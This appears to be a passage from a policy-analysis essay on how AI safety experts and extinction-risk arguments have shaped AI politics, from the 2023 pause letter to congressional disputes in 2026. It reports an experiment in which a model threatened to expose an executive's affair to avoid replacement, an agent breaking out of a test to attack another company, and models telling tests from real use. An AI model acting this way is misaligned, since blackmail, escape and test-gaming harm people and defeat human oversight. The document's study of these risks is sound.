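In the open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. If they would not, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The reasons given ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed the letter, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell,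 Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

All three signed the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published two months later. Bengio signed again, as did Representative Ted Lieu, hundreds of other academics, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared Bengio's Turing Award. The statement said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no cause, probability, date or remedy, which made it easy to sign for people who disagreed about all four, including executives who had no intention of pausing.

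Officials responded differently to the two texts. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published their own letter. They shared some of the concerns in the pause letter, found parts of it alarmist, and asked political leaders to hold a global summit. No government imposed a moratorium. Frazier (2024) concluded in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the pause letter had attracted headlines but done nothing to slow AI down.

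The extinction statement received more attention in speeches. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that governments had to take the experts' warnings seriously. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement in September, as did Rishi Sunak in his October speech announcing Britain's AI Safety Institute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), prominent Chinese figures who signed the statement and took part in the Bletchley Park summit helped to legitimise AI safety as a possible policy priority in China, though one secondary to economic growth.

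A quotation shows that an official found a text useful, but not that it changed the official's mind. Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of the three companies six days before the statement appeared. For him, at least, the statement probably gave public backing to something he had already heard in private. Haas allows for this kind of influence, but it would be due as much to the meeting as to the signatures.

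The signatories as a group were not an epistemic community. Many were experts, but the list also included politicians and executives, and they had agreed to only one sentence. The term better fits the smaller network of researchers who had worked on these risks for years and supplied most of the arguments behind the statement.

### AI safety researchers and Haas's four features

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made the most direct study of how this network forms and spreads its ideas. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, they examined four areas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one AI safety community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide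 how to do the most good, and longtermism gives great weight to the interests of future generations.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and decides to build a career around reducing AI risks. After taking a job at a technology company, the student keeps up with safety research through the community's online forums. In this way the community trains its own recruits and places them in companies, universities and policy organisations, often with philanthropic money.

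The study describes a culture, so it doesn't measure how many people follow this path or how often they change policy. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors were critical of the influence a few wealthy industrialists have over computer science. Ahmed and colleagues also define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does, by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, without requiring shared causal beliefs or a common policy aim. Their evidence is therefore more relevant to those two of Haas's features than to the others.

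Shared values are the easiest feature to establish. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and reports that effective altruism, which treats preventing existential catastrophe as a long-term moral priority, has heavily influenced it. Hinton and Bengio came by a different route, having spent decades building neural networks before they warned about them. Frazier observes that the community has no formal membership and includes people with quite different backgrounds and financial interests. They nonetheless share the judgement that an unlikely catastrophe deserves serious effort now.

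Most members share the causal beliefs that developers don't know how to give a highly capable system exactly the goals they intend, that such a system might resist correction, and that competition encourages companies to take risks. They disagree about how strongly each of these holds and how likely disaster is as a result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, expects misaligned superintelligence to disempower and destroy humanity, while many researchers at AI companies think that testing and better training could prevent this.

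Tests of validity are a weak point. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations.

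With a sample of only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%, so such checks could occur in about a quarter of papers. Navaie coded all ten himself, and he was proposing a code of research practice to fix the problem. His explanation of why the problem is difficult is more persuasive than the count. Researchers can show that a model is capable by showing it succeed, but to show that it is safe, they have to

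establish that it won't fail in ways nobody has tested, and perhaps rule out that it behaves well only because it has detected a test.

Peter Haas lets an epistemic community judge validity by its own standards, which the rest of the world need not accept. In a footnote he contrasts this with the definition used by Ernst Haas, another political scientist, who expected such communities to submit to outside tests. AI safety researchers have internal practices of this kind, such as public forecasts and detailed criticism on forums, so they may meet Peter Haas's standard. But officials who can't assess a forum argument need some other reason to trust it, and in ozone science peer-reviewed measurements provided one.

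The community is also divided over policy. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly control AI development worldwide, while many others want companies to test models and report the results as development continues. Both groups want to prevent catastrophe, but their proposals are incompatible. Where they did agree, on testing, members of the community took government posts, the last step in Haas's account. In April 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on alignment, its head of AI safety.

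The network's members therefore share values and have a fairly similar account of how harm might occur, but they agree less on evidence and remedies. The network fits Haas's definition best when the subject is testing frontier models.

### The dispute over probabilities

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have outstanding records on shorter-term questions. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the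 chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first.

These figures are not directly comparable, because a takeover need not kill everyone and the questions cover different periods. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median was higher, at 10%. A specific route to an outcome can't be more probable than the outcome itself, so people with settled estimates would not produce this pattern, although different people answered the two questions.

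One alternative is to divide the risk into steps. In a 2021 report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI systems that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
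| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 5%. Raising only the two 40% estimates to 70% would give about 16%. The method makes it clear where people disagree, but it doesn't determine which numbers they should use. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate, as an insurer would for house fires, and nobody can score the forecast until it is too late to matter.

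Critics conclude that officials should not treat these numbers as expert knowledge. If specialists in the same field can differ by a factor of more than ten and have no agreed way to settle the disagreement, their shared tests of validity don't cover the question governments most want answered. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the fear of extinction, so officials who wanted a reason to do nothing could cite someone with equal credentials.

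### Critics who reject the problem

Other critics set aside the question of probability and argue that the community has chosen the wrong problem. When the pause letter appeared, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied that the harms of AI were already occurring and came from the decisions of people and companies.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared texts by MIRI, DAIR and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. MIRI treats human survival as the main issue and calls for global control. Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to abundance. DAIR wants marginalised communities to decide which technologies to build and which to refuse. Further evidence about how models behave would not settle this dispute, because they disagree about what would count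 as a good future. But one text per camp can't show what everyone in that camp believes.

Research is also split. *Mind the Gap!* used a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly worked within their own fields, with few links between them. Dunlop describes Jeremy Youde's study of AIDS policy in South Africa, which used the term "counter-epistemic community" for experts who offered a rival account of the disease and different remedies. AI ethics resembles such a community in having its own values, evidence and policy aims. The comparison is limited, because the South African group rejected well-established medical findings, whereas discrimination by automated systems is well documented.

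Some critics also suspect the community's motives, since warnings about an all-powerful technology can make the companies that sell it look impressive. The companies may well benefit, but the worry is older than they are. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes.

### Whether expert disagreement has narrowed

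Defenders of the community can point out that the experts in Haas's own cases disagreed among themselves. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed nuclear arms control were several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals, yet they helped create an understanding that the superpowers adopted. Ozone scientists also disagreed about their projections before 1985.

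People may not need to agree on the probability of catastrophe either. Someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both support testing. Agreement matters more for drastic measures such as a worldwide halt, which could be sensible at 20% but hard to defend at 0.01%.

Governments have also tried to organise expert judgement themselves. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the Bletchley Park summit and involves about 100 experts, including people nominated by some 30 countries. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it reviews evidence without recommending particular policies. The first full edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and others thought a modest probability justified attention. The second, in February 2026, again recorded wide disagreement,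 but also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results harder to trust.

The report therefore contributes more to shared tests of validity than to the forecasts. It gives officials one reviewed account of the evidence, including where experts disagree, and critics of existential risk arguments can help write it.

In September 2026 more than 20 scientists from universities and AI laboratories published a paper on an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce still better AI systems. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Academics and laboratory scientists both put their names to the argument, which matters because the idea had long seemed speculative. But they chose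 to write together, so their agreement is poor evidence of what the whole field thinks. Their forecast is more useful than the extinction statement in one respect, because by 2028 people will be able to check whether AI systems are completing such projects.

Judging by these documents, disagreement has narrowed about what AI systems can do, but much less about where this will lead. In 2023 experts could still dispute whether an AI agent would ever break out of a test and attack another company. The Hugging Face breach settled that question. It does not show that a more capable agent would permanently escape human control, and someone who believed in 2023 that better safeguards would work could still believe it.

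The problem definition has softened a little. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that society should consider long-term risks, but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). The organisation still works mainly on present and near-future problems. That position leaves room for cooperation on testing and company accountability, though probably not on making extinction the first priority.

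### Great-power rivalry in the United States and China

Kalish compares the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 to explain why a network with many of the required attributes failed to gain lasting influence in either country. He blames great-power rivalry. In his account, the Biden administration was initially receptive to safety regulation, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a return to strategic priorities then sidelined the community. China's government supported ethical principles for AI and involved some of the experts, but gave priority to ideological conformity and national security. Both governments treated AI as a source of power and could ignore advice that conflicted with pursuing that power.

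Kalish's work is a student thesis, submitted in April 2025 at the College of William & Mary, so it has not had the scrutiny of a journal article. Its comparison is useful because the two political systems are so different. If experts lost influence in both, the American Senate or the result of one American election cannot be the whole explanation. But both countries are also great powers in the same competition. To show that rivalry made the difference, he would need a country outside that competition where experts kept their influence. Britain is one possible comparison, though it too moved from safety to security in February 2025, after the period Kalish covers.

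The timing also makes it difficult to attribute the community's loss of influence to rivalry with China. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so rivalry was strong both when the community was gaining influence in 2023 and when it was losing it. Rivalry could explain the loss if it intensified, or if officials began to see safety rules as a handicap in the competition, but then we would need to explain why officials changed their view.

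The evidence from China is more mixed than "sidelined" suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment, concern began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and gained legitimacy in 2023. After Bletchley Park, an internationally connected group developed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could represent the country in discussions of AI governance. Kalish can reply that taking part in international meetings is very different from securing binding rules, and Carnegie agrees that growth came first. The two accounts differ mainly over how much influence counts as success.

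Kalish's conclusion is consistent with Haas, who wrote that the distribution of power strongly influences how far governments follow expert networks. The ozone scientists he studied succeeded largely by winning over the most powerful state and the largest producer. But rivalry can also give governments a reason to listen to experts. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, argues that both countries would suffer from a misaligned system and so share an interest in joint risk assessment. This is an opinion piece, and a shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation. Still, in September 2026, with the competition as intense as ever, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which one would not expect from Kalish's argument alone.

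## Punctuated equilibrium and the changing image of AI

To explain why American officials came to see AI safety rules as a handicap, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones would look at what people think an issue is about and which institutions get to decide it. Rivalry with China can't explain the change on its own.

### How small changes give way to large ones

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones argued that Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time and leave the rest to specialists, typically a committee, an agency, the industry it oversees and some experts. A venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as a committee, an agency or a state legislature. A policy image is the prevailing public understanding of an issue, combining facts and emotional tone. Specialists have a policy monopoly if they control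 the only venue for an issue and outsiders accept a policy image that gives them no reason to interfere.

Civilian nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s Americans mostly associated it with cheap electricity and scientific progress. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single joint committee controlled nuclear legislation in Congress. In the 1960s some scientists began to question reactor safety in public, and local opponents and environmental groups took up their doubts. Opponents who could not persuade the joint committee went to the courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Journalists reported on the hearings these bodies held, and the coverage attracted more opponents, who tried still more venues. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

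While a monopoly lasts, the specialists answer complaints with small adjustments, so policy changes little. This is called negative feedback. Once the image changes, each new participant or venue makes the next one more likely, which is positive feedback. It can produce a punctuation, which is a large, abrupt change in attention or policy after a long period of small changes.

A punctuation is an actual change in policy, while Kingdon's policy window is only an opportunity for one. A punctuation can happen without a focusing event; for example, no single disaster turned Americans against nuclear power. A policy image is broader than a frame, which is one speaker's way of presenting an issue. A senator can use the competition frame in a speech, but competition becomes the policy image only when most people involved take that view for granted.

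### What the statistics can show

The theory has a statistical form. Researchers take a measure of attention or spending, A, and calculate its percentage change in each period t:

change(t) = 100 × (A(t) − A(t−1)) / A(t−1)

They then look at how the changes are distributed. If governments responded in proportion to a large number of independent signals, most changes would be moderate and the distribution would be close to the normal bell curve. Baumgartner and Jones expect a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes and "fat tails", meaning more extreme changes than a bell curve would produce. Kurtosis measures this as the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance:

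kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²

Here x is the change in one period. Raising the deviations to the fourth power gives great weight to extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and higher values indicate long periods of small changes with rare large jumps.

Suppose a hypothetical budget rises by 2% in each of nine years, falls by 2% in each of nine others, rises by 30% in one year and falls by 30% in another. The mean change is zero, the variance is 93.6 and the kurtosis is about 9.2. A budget that rose or fell by about 9.7% every year, equally often, would have almost the same variance but a kurtosis of 1. Variance alone would not distinguish a budget that usually changes little and occasionally changes a lot from one that changes by a moderate amount every year.

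Jones, Baumgartner and James True found the expected pattern in American federal budgets by pooling annual changes across dozens of spending categories since the late 1940s. Nobody can do this for AI risk yet. With n changes, kurtosis cannot exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), so the maximum for four annual changes is about 2.3, below the normal distribution's value of 3, even if one change is enormous. The count of state AI laws discussed earlier gives only two changes, rises of 167% and then 15%, and any two different numbers have a kurtosis of exactly 1.

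Quarterly figures would avoid the ceiling, but the result could still depend entirely on one event. Eleven quarters without change and one large jump, for example, would have a kurtosis of about 10. Percentages also exaggerate changes from a small base. The number of congressional witnesses on AI rose by 628% between 2022 and 2023, from a starting point of 18.

Even a long data series would not show why attention jumps. The cause could be feedback between images and venues, or AI itself could have advanced in jumps and officials responded in proportion. To distinguish between such explanations, Jones and Baumgartner compare stages of policymaking. If institutions resist change and then overreact, the jumps should be more extreme in laws and budgets, which need broad agreement, than in hearings, which a chair can call alone. This would be a useful test for AI after another decade or two.

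It's also doubtful that AI policy had an equilibrium to punctuate. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe AI between 2019 and 2022 as an issue without settled coalitions, a clear problem definition or an obvious institutional home. Federal documents from the period shared an optimistic image of AI, but no committee or agency controlled AI policy as the joint committee had controlled nuclear power. When the alarm of 2023 led governments to build new institutions, there were few established arrangements to displace. The part of the theory that applies best to AI is therefore the relationship between images and venues, which researchers can follow in individual hearings.

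### From safety to competition

The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), an essay from a free-market think tank, contrasts two Senate hearings. On 16 May 2023 a Judiciary subcommittee held "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", where senators and witnesses discussed new federal regulators, licences, compulsory audits and an international regulatory body. On 8 May 2025 the Commerce Committee held "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the AI supply chain, and he and other senators spoke of the burden of European and state rules.

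Sam Altman, who had suggested licensing at the first hearing, said at the second that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". He also complained that companies could not comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

The contrast is real, but it doesn't show that senators changed their minds. A Democrat chaired the first hearing and a Republican the second, and the two committees have different responsibilities. A Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology is likely to ask who is liable for harm, while the Commerce Committee is likely to ask what an industry needs. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this, since people with different jobs see an issue differently, but it makes the change of venue hard to separate from the change of image. Altman's reversal is better evidence of a changed climate because he held the same post both times, though R Street suggests that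 he was partly adapting to a new White House.

The competition image was also available from the start. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that the same Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the May 2023 hearing. Leach read about 15 hours of testimony and grouped passages into themes. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: AI would bring tremendous benefits, its development was inevitable, and American companies were building a technology that would advance American values. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

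Democrats expressed these beliefs too. At the first hearing, Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open societies. Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but didn't expect anyone to pause development in what he called a gold rush. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh security and misuse against preserving America's lead.

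Leach's study doesn't count its themes, so it can't show how often they appeared or whether they outweighed talk of danger. Leach set out to trace industry influence and is openly critical of it. Leach reports that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21, which would make them just under half. Still, the quotations show that the competition image predates 2025. That year, officials gave more weight to an argument that both parties had already accepted.

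The Paris summit of February 2025 made the new emphasis international. Vance warned delegates that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. About 60 countries endorsed a closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government, whose reasons differed from Vance's, wanted more practical detail on global governance and thought the text did not address national security enough.

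Days later, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

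These new names are better evidence of a change in AI's image than of a change in the two bodies' work. Both continued to test models for dangerous capabilities, and the American institute had never had regulatory powers. The word "security" brings to mind a hostile person, so it fits misuse better than loss of control, where the danger comes from the system itself.

### The case for putting competition first

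The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 25 June 2025, states the competition view in full. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, called AI the space race of the 21st century and the central technology of a new Cold War. He said the country that leads in AI may determine the balance of power, and that China's rulers are trying to take the lead through stolen technology, smuggled chips, subsidies and surveillance. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, said American innovation depends on free enterprise. He thought the United States could lose if it gave in to its fears and slowed down enough for China to overtake it.

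These premises imply that a safety rule could make the world less safe. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most powerful systems will belong to a government that wants them for censorship and control. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous can still accept this argument if they believe the danger is greater in Chinese hands.

R Street also claims that the 2023 debate was alarmist, or in its words "far more fear-based". It says the Biden administration wrote about AI in ominous tones, and senators considered schemes that would treat developers as guilty of hypothetical harms until they proved their innocence. R Street blames similar thinking for weak innovation and investment in Europe. It fears that state legislation will have the same effect in America, where legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, mostly at the state level, in the first four months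 of 2025. It accepts some rules, and recommends transparency, best practices and targeted liability.

Critics who call warnings about AI alarmist claim both that the dangers are exaggerated and that the proposed remedies are misguided. The Hugging Face breach is evidence against the first claim but does little to weaken the second. Licensing public products, for example, might have done nothing to contain an unreleased model during a test.

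The weakest step in the competition argument is the assumption that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI policy, told the committee that the two countries' relative speed is what matters. The United States could take more care and keep its lead if it also slowed China down, mainly by stopping the smuggling of chips. That depends on export controls working, but Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips to China in the previous year.

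### Loss of control at the China committee

Beall also used the hearing to bring up superintelligence, a subject that had become unfashionable in Washington. He said the United States was in two races, the familiar one with China for economic and military advantage and another toward superintelligence. He described the second as humanity against time, because people might lose control of such systems whoever built them. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of models or use them as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing about limits.

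Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require highly capable AI to be aligned with human values. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which his company's model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional firm, with access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, but stressed that the situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen such behaviour in ordinary use.

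Other members followed, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a state that lost control of its AI might create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Seth Moulton proposed something like the Geneva Conventions for AI, and Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that automate AI research.

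The speakers kept the competition image and presented loss of control as part of it, which is hard to explain if a new image simply replaces an old one. Clark told the committee that Americans could manage the risk at home but not in China, which made a danger common to all advanced AI a reason to worry about a rival. A Republican could then take the subject seriously without seeming to want to slow American industry. The drawback is that the remedy most likely to appeal to such an audience, tighter chip controls, would do nothing about a model that escaped from an American company.

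The committee was also a limited venue, because it can investigate and hold hearings but the House gave it no authority to advance legislation. Its members could still take the idea elsewhere, and Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act 13 months later. The Hugging Face breach might have led him to do so anyway, but by then he had at least thought about the subject.

Transformer found the mood more grounded and probably more durable than in the spring of 2023, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking. Severe risk did not become a priority for the White House or for Congress as a whole during the rest of 2025, so the hearing is better described as a small venue where the subject was still discussed.

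Another contest over venue that same week concerned a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have closed the venues where most AI law was being made. Transformer reported that several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, opposed the plan, as did Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators who agreed about the race with China did not necessarily agree that only Washington should make the rules.

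By December 2026 some Democrats were using the competition image to argue for regulation. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren after a hearing that dealt with whether powerful Nvidia chips could have reached China. She concluded that technology billionaires could not regulate themselves and that Congress had to regulate them.

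### How AI became partisan

Americans did not divide by party over AI at first. Jacobson and colleagues studied why, and what changed, by combining a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address.

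The parties disagreed about the means, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. The partisan gap also varied by use. In policing, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while for self-driving vehicles the figures were 28% and 31%.

Jacobson and colleagues then studied four cases from the few state laws regulating AI that passed between 2019 and 2022. The Illinois case covers a law and a later amendment.

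| Measure | What legislators argued about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Whether to demand proof that it was free of bias, or only public access to how it worked | Unanimous, after sponsors dropped the demand for proof |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
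| Illinois, 2021: amendment on hiring | Making employers report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Pausing purchases by police and schools | Republicans split |

They identified four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can make legislators respond along party lines. One is how the problem is defined. Defining it as one of transparency united the parties in Idaho, whereas defining it as racial bias brought in an older dispute. Another is the choice of policy tool. Illinois Republicans who had accepted a notice to job applicants objected to compulsory reports.

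A third trigger is who takes part in the debate. In Colorado's insurance debate, insurers and business groups faced civil rights and consumer organisations, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, which only two witnesses opposed. Companies that feel threatened by AI can also persuade Republicans to support regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho law because software that recommended releasing defendants without bail would cost its members business.

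The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem, the network of people and institutions that deals with an established field such as criminal justice or education. AI fits into many fields, so advocates can choose one where the parties are less divided. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Colorado's sponsors, for example, combined policing with schools, so legislators did not treat facial recognition only as a dispute about the police. Venue shopping, the older concept, means looking for a sympathetic institution. Moving a bill from the Judiciary Committee to the Commerce Committee is venue shopping, while presenting the same bill as consumer protection instead of civil rights is subsystem shopping. The speakers at the China hearing did something similar when they presented loss of control as a national security issue.

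About 2% of the legislators answered the survey, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The case studies include only measures that passed, so they can't show how partisanship stops a bill from passing. None of them concerned severe risk, and all came before ChatGPT's release or within months of it. Applying the triggers to frontier AI therefore takes some guesswork.

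With that caution, they fit recent events quite well. Loss of control is a new problem that neither party owns, and testing and disclosure are fairly mild tools, so both parties should be able to agree on them. Agreement should become harder as the proposals get stronger. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early support for weak rules can be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats expect stronger rules to follow and Republicans do not.

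The FRONTIER Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, may be an example. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that in November 2026 Trahan was revising it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wanted audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

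Democrats are also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between those who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. The division was sharper after the election. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Trump, meanwhile, declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", the name his administration now uses for AI in general, so the same word referred to a danger for one side and a national asset for the other.

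### The dispute over an AI committee

In November 2026 Democrats began to argue about where the new Congress should deal with AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the discussion together. He had some leverage because he had not yet endorsed either candidate for Senate majority leader. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, he thought Congress had made too little progress since Democrats formed their working group on AI three years earlier. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, supported the idea and spoke of a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress also called for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, arguing that automated AI research was a significant and urgent threat.

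Lawmakers with committees of their own were less keen. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Cruz said it made no sense to take AI away from the Commerce Committee and other committees, though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. In the House, some incoming chairs lobbied against a special panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out such a panel. Chuck Schumer, whom Democratic senators re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not said where he stood.

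For Baumgartner and Jones, this dispute would be about more than status, because the choice of committee affects which image of AI prevails. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* reports that Zoe Lofgren, the likely chair of the House Science Committee, lists AI with quantum computing and fusion as a research field with a history of bipartisan cooperation. The Commerce Committee under Cruz has approached AI mainly as an industry. A committee created because of automated AI research would be more likely to start from loss of control. But members would still have to agree on its subject, and if it also covered jobs, data centres and children, it could give severe risk as little time as Schumer's forums did in 2023.

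Critics of a new committee also have a reasonable case. Existing committees have experienced staff and established relationships with the agencies that would carry out a law, and a new committee could add another group with the power to delay.

A new committee's influence depends largely on whether it can send bills to the floor. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on energy independence and global warming, over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee. The select committee could hold hearings but not advance legislation. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 went through Energy and Commerce instead, where Democrats had replaced Dingell with Henry Waxman. Replacing Dingell probably did more for the bill than creating the select committee, which Republicans abolished after they won back the House.

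Unlike Pelosi's panel, the joint committee on nuclear power could send bills to both chambers. For two decades it used its position to promote the industry and keep critics out. A powerful AI committee could do the same if its members came to depend on the companies for expertise. Advocates of regulation might then regret replacing the scattered committees, since opponents of nuclear power made progress largely by finding other venues where they could make their case.

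## Why policy windows close and reopen

The argument about a new committee depends on Congress still caring about severe AI risk in 2027. Senators also had ambitious plans for AI in 2023, but most of those plans had failed within two years. Kingdon gave five reasons why a policy window closes. People may think they have dealt with the problem, or they may have failed to get action and be unwilling to spend more time on it. The event that alarmed them may fade, and the officials who cared may leave. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal. In a passage reproduced in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, Kingdon wrote that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

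### What closed the window of 2023

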